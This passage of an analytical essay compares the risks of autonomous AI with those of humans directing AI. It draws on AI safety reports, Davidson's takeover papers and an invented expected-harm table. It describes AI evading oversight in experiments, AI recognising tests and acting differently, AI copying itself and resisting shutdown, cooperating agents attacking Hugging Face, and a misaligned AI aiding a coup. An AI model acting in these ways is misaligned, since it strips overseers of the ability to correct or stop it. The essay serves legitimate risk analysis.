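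These studies also tested AI that people used as a tool, so they can't show what happens to people when AI runs without them. Terziyan and colleagues nevertheless use one table of studies to justify both the rising human curve and the falling one. They overstate their case when they write that the decline is already under way, even though they acknowledge that only long-term observation can test their argument.

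Their evidence for the benefits of autonomy has a similar problem. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games and beat an earlier version 100 to 0, and a learned controller cut the energy used for cooling commercial buildings by 9% to 13%. In both cases, people chose the goal and could switch the system off. These examples support using learned controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, but not removing the people who oversee them. The supplement also cites a hospital study in which an AI warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was associated with an 18.7% fall in deaths, but doctors still treated the patients.

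The word "aligned" is a bigger problem. One of the article's own assumptions is that autonomous AI may not steer industry in line with human values. The claim that autonomy is the smaller risk applies only if somebody prevents this, and the main dispute is whether anybody can.

The two claims are also in tension. Layered governance needs outside overseers who understand the AI systems and have the power to correct them. If the first claim is right and human control becomes obsolete, it's hard to see who these overseers would be. AI systems could do some of the overseeing, but people would then have to trust those systems for the same reasons they had to trust the original ones.

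Terziyan and colleagues also compare well-governed autonomy with badly governed human control. A fairer comparison would assume the same quality of governance for both. Short-sighted managers who would misuse an obedient AI system would also be the ones to buy an autonomous one, choose its incentives and decide how much to spend on its safeguards. Well-governed human control, with tested operators and independent safety layers, is a much stronger alternative to autonomy than the human control described in the article.

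Hayek's argument against central planning is about who has the information, not whose wishes the economy serves. Markets serve people mainly because people do the buying, own the companies and work for them. AI agents that traded with one another could be extremely efficient and still produce little that anybody wanted, as in Critch's production web. If most of those agents used the same AI model, one mistake could affect all of them at once, which would make the result more like a planned economy than a market.

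The analogy still supports the idea that a person with less information than a machine shouldn't try to approve its every decision. But a company can delegate thousands of decisions about valves and still decide for itself what the plant is for.

### Why losing control could be worse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a narrower definition of loss of control than the one used so far. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its planning on the difference between these two cases. If regaining control is extremely costly, people can still choose to do it, for instance by shutting down data centres that hospitals depend on. If it is impossible, they have to live with the result indefinitely, although that need not mean extinction.

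According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave them the opportunity. Replacing operators with controllers that can move only a couple of valves therefore doesn't create this danger by itself. The danger grows as companies connect the systems to more of the economy and give them wider permissions.

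The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. They could not work alone for long enough, and when they tried to evade oversight in experiments, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The attack on Hugging Face in July makes this less reassuring, because hundreds of agents cooperated in it and OpenAI did not link them to the attack until days later. But people did stop the agents, so the attack was not a loss of control as the report defines it.

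Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is, partly because the estimate depends on a chain of uncertain premises. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, based on four premises: people could build AI capable of this, competition will lead them to build it, some of it will be misaligned, and disempowering humanity would help such AI achieve many different goals. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 66% sure of all four, while someone who is 50% sure of each should be only 6% sure. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore produce a tenfold difference in the overall estimate.

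In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competition as separate ways for a disaster to start, and ask what would prevent people from stopping it and recovering. They deliberately don't estimate a probability. They also distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of any real influence over its future. Evidence that AI could cause severe damage is not evidence of any of these. People live in many places and can adapt, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or recover.

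This emphasis on recovery supports the strongest reason to fear autonomous AI more than human rulers. Voters can remove a government, workers can strike, courts can break up a company, and dictators eventually die. An AI system that could copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown would have none of these weaknesses. The difference matters even if human misuse is more common, because people can learn from a disaster only if they can still change something afterwards.

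### Why people could be worse

Human rulers have been replaceable largely because they needed other people. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by letting a small group seize power without many others' cooperation.

Automated industry would make such a seizure easier. A government that wanted to cut off a rebellious city's electricity would normally need engineers to do it, and some of them would have relatives there. If AI ran the power stations and obeyed one official, he wouldn't need anyone else's consent. Strikes wouldn't work either if the trucks, warehouses and factories could run without staff. The usual claim that people can oppose a human ruler is therefore weakest when AI does most of the work.

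Power is still fairly widely distributed. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. But a small group might be able to concentrate power without a coup. In a scenario discussed in 80,000 Hours' interview with Hadshar, elections continue and people vote for the candidate who offers them the most material benefits. Voters are getting rich, so few object, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This could be harder to resist than a coup because there would be no obvious moment to act.

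Having a person in charge of AI doesn't protect everyone else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that one group can have control while another has lost it. By this definition, a dictator with obedient AI is in control and his subjects aren't. It makes little difference to the subjects whether a person or a machine rules them, unless one is kinder or easier to remove. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the food supply they depend on.

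### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by people would be worse than one by AI, though he calls the piece, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while AI developers try to reward kindness and honesty. Developers can also monitor an AI much more closely than society can monitor a person. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

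But the comparison has to be between the people and AI systems that would seize power, since a randomly chosen person or AI system would not. Davidson accepts that this makes AI look worse, because its values could vary much more than people's do.

An invented example shows why. Suppose moral scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If any person or AI system scoring below −2 would seize power, about 2% of people and 16% of AI systems would do so. Although AI systems would be morally better than people on average, those that seized power would be worse than the people who did, with an average score of −3.6 compared with −2.4.

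Davidson thinks that whether an AI system seizes power may depend more on whether it respects limits than on how good its long-term goals are. Its developers could fail to teach it restraint but still give it fairly good goals. But the people most likely to seize power are probably unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. He also expects an AI system capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

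He based his favourable view of AI on the chatbots of early 2025, which he described as cooperative and kind. He warned that later systems might learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in kindness, especially in manufacturing, logistics and engineering, where AI doesn't serve people directly. His optimism therefore applies least to the systems that would run industry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are more like the later systems he warned about than the chatbots he described.

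On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, some replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that training often produces goals nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead. This shows that AI can learn the wrong goal, but it is weaker evidence that AI would have incomprehensible goals, since the goal of reaching a particular spot is easy to understand.

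Another objection was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone, because hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. Someone answered that nobody has ever had absolute power, and that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. The reply was that most human desires involve other people, whether the ruler wants to be loved or feared. Tyranny, unlike extinction, also leaves some chance that life will improve.

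That last point is the best argument for preferring a human takeover. But it compares tyranny with extinction, and an AI takeover might not lead to extinction. A cruel human ruler who could never be removed might be worse than an AI system that took power and treated people well. One commenter on Davidson's arguments thought that they actually favoured human takeover, with considerable uncertainty. That reading is reasonable, since so much depends on guesses about the values of AI systems that don't exist yet.

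### Five assumptions that decide the ranking

The first assumption concerns how likely the AI's aims are to be acceptable. Developers can't easily test this, because AI models now often recognise tests and may behave differently in real use. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than about a valve.

Which danger is greater also depends on who directs the AI. A plant manager who answers to a board, a regulator and her own staff is much less likely to do great harm than an official who answers to nobody. It also depends on whether people could reverse a mistake, and on how independent the systems are of one another, since companies that use the same model may all fail at once.

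Finally, the answer depends on how much harm delay would do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. If AI would prevent thousands of deaths a year by making better decisions, those deaths will continue for as long as people stay in charge. Someone who is unsure whether the AI is aligned has to weigh those deaths against the chance of a permanent disaster.

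A simple formula puts these assumptions together:

expected harm = p × [(1 − s) × 1 + s × 100] + d

Here p is the chance that the AI's aims, or people's uses of it, are unacceptable, and s is the chance that people can't reverse the resulting harm. Reversible harm counts as 1 and permanent harm as 100. The last term, d, is the harm from delay and ordinary human mistakes while people stay in charge, so it is zero for autonomous AI.

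All the values are invented. In the starting row, autonomous AI has a 10% chance of having unacceptable aims, with a 50% chance that the resulting harm would be permanent. People have a 20% chance of misusing AI, with a 10% chance that the resulting harm would be permanent. The loss from delay is set at 1. Each of the other rows changes these values.

| Assumptions | Harm from autonomous AI | Harm from people directing AI | Less harmful |
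|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5.1 | 3.2 | People |
| Chance of unacceptable AI aims is 3% | 1.5 | 3.2 | AI |
| AI helps rulers stay in power, so misuse has a 50% chance of being permanent | 5.1 | 11.1 | AI |
| Independent systems cut the chance of permanent harm from AI to 10% | 1.1 | 3.2 | AI |
| Delay costs 4 | 5.1 | 6.2 | AI |
| Chance of unacceptable AI aims is 3%, and better institutions cut misuse to 2% | 1.5 | 1.2 | People |

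Changing one assumption can reverse the ranking. With the other starting values fixed, autonomous AI becomes less harmful than people directing AI when the chance of unacceptable aims falls below about 6%. Nobody can currently tell whether the real figure for a future AI system is 3% or 10%, so nobody can rank the two with confidence. The last row also shows why the comparison by Terziyan and colleagues is unfair. Better AI is less harmful than badly governed people in the second row, but more harmful than well-governed people in the last row.

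The ranking also depends on the weight given to permanent harm. If that weight were 1,000 instead of 100, counting the harm of delay as 4 instead of 1 would no longer change the ranking. This helps explain why people who worry most about extinction are willing to wait a long time for better evidence, while people who expect mostly reversible mistakes find the wait hard to justify.

The table also oversimplifies by treating the assumptions as separate. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could lower the chance that AI has unacceptable aims. But it could also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool, increasing the harm from people directing AI.

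### Arrangements that carry both risks

In most real arrangements, a person sets the goals and AI does much of the rest, which can combine the two dangers. A reply to *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because he couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If its aims differed from his, he might have made it easier for the AI to take power for itself. A misaligned AI could encourage this by offering ambitious people its help against their rivals.

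People might also give up control deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decisions to release highly independent AI systems as a possible cause of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that some people might do this out of malice, and others because they believe AI should be freer or have become emotionally attached to it. If a disaster followed, it would be pointless to ask whether the person or the AI caused it.

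Whether a mixed arrangement is safer than one controlled by the AI or the person alone depends on who can act without the other's consent. The table's starting values give a 10% chance that the AI's aims are unacceptable and a 20% chance that the person would misuse it. Assume these chances are independent. If either can take a dangerous action alone, the chance that at least one is willing to do so is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If both have to agree, the chance that both are willing is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

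A power company could apply this by requiring both the AI and a person to agree before anyone cuts off a district or raises a safety limit. A person alone should be able to stop the AI. The AI could then refuse a harmful order, which protects people from a bad manager, but it would not be allowed to prevent its own shutdown. This limited independence is safer than full autonomy, though it would work only if the AI couldn't get around the restriction.

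The 2% figure also depends on the person and the AI being unable to influence each other. A capable AI system might persuade the person to agree, or the person might retrain the AI until it stopped refusing. Changes to the AI's goals should need approval from several people who don't all answer to the same boss, because an executive who could retrain the AI alone could easily get past its refusal.
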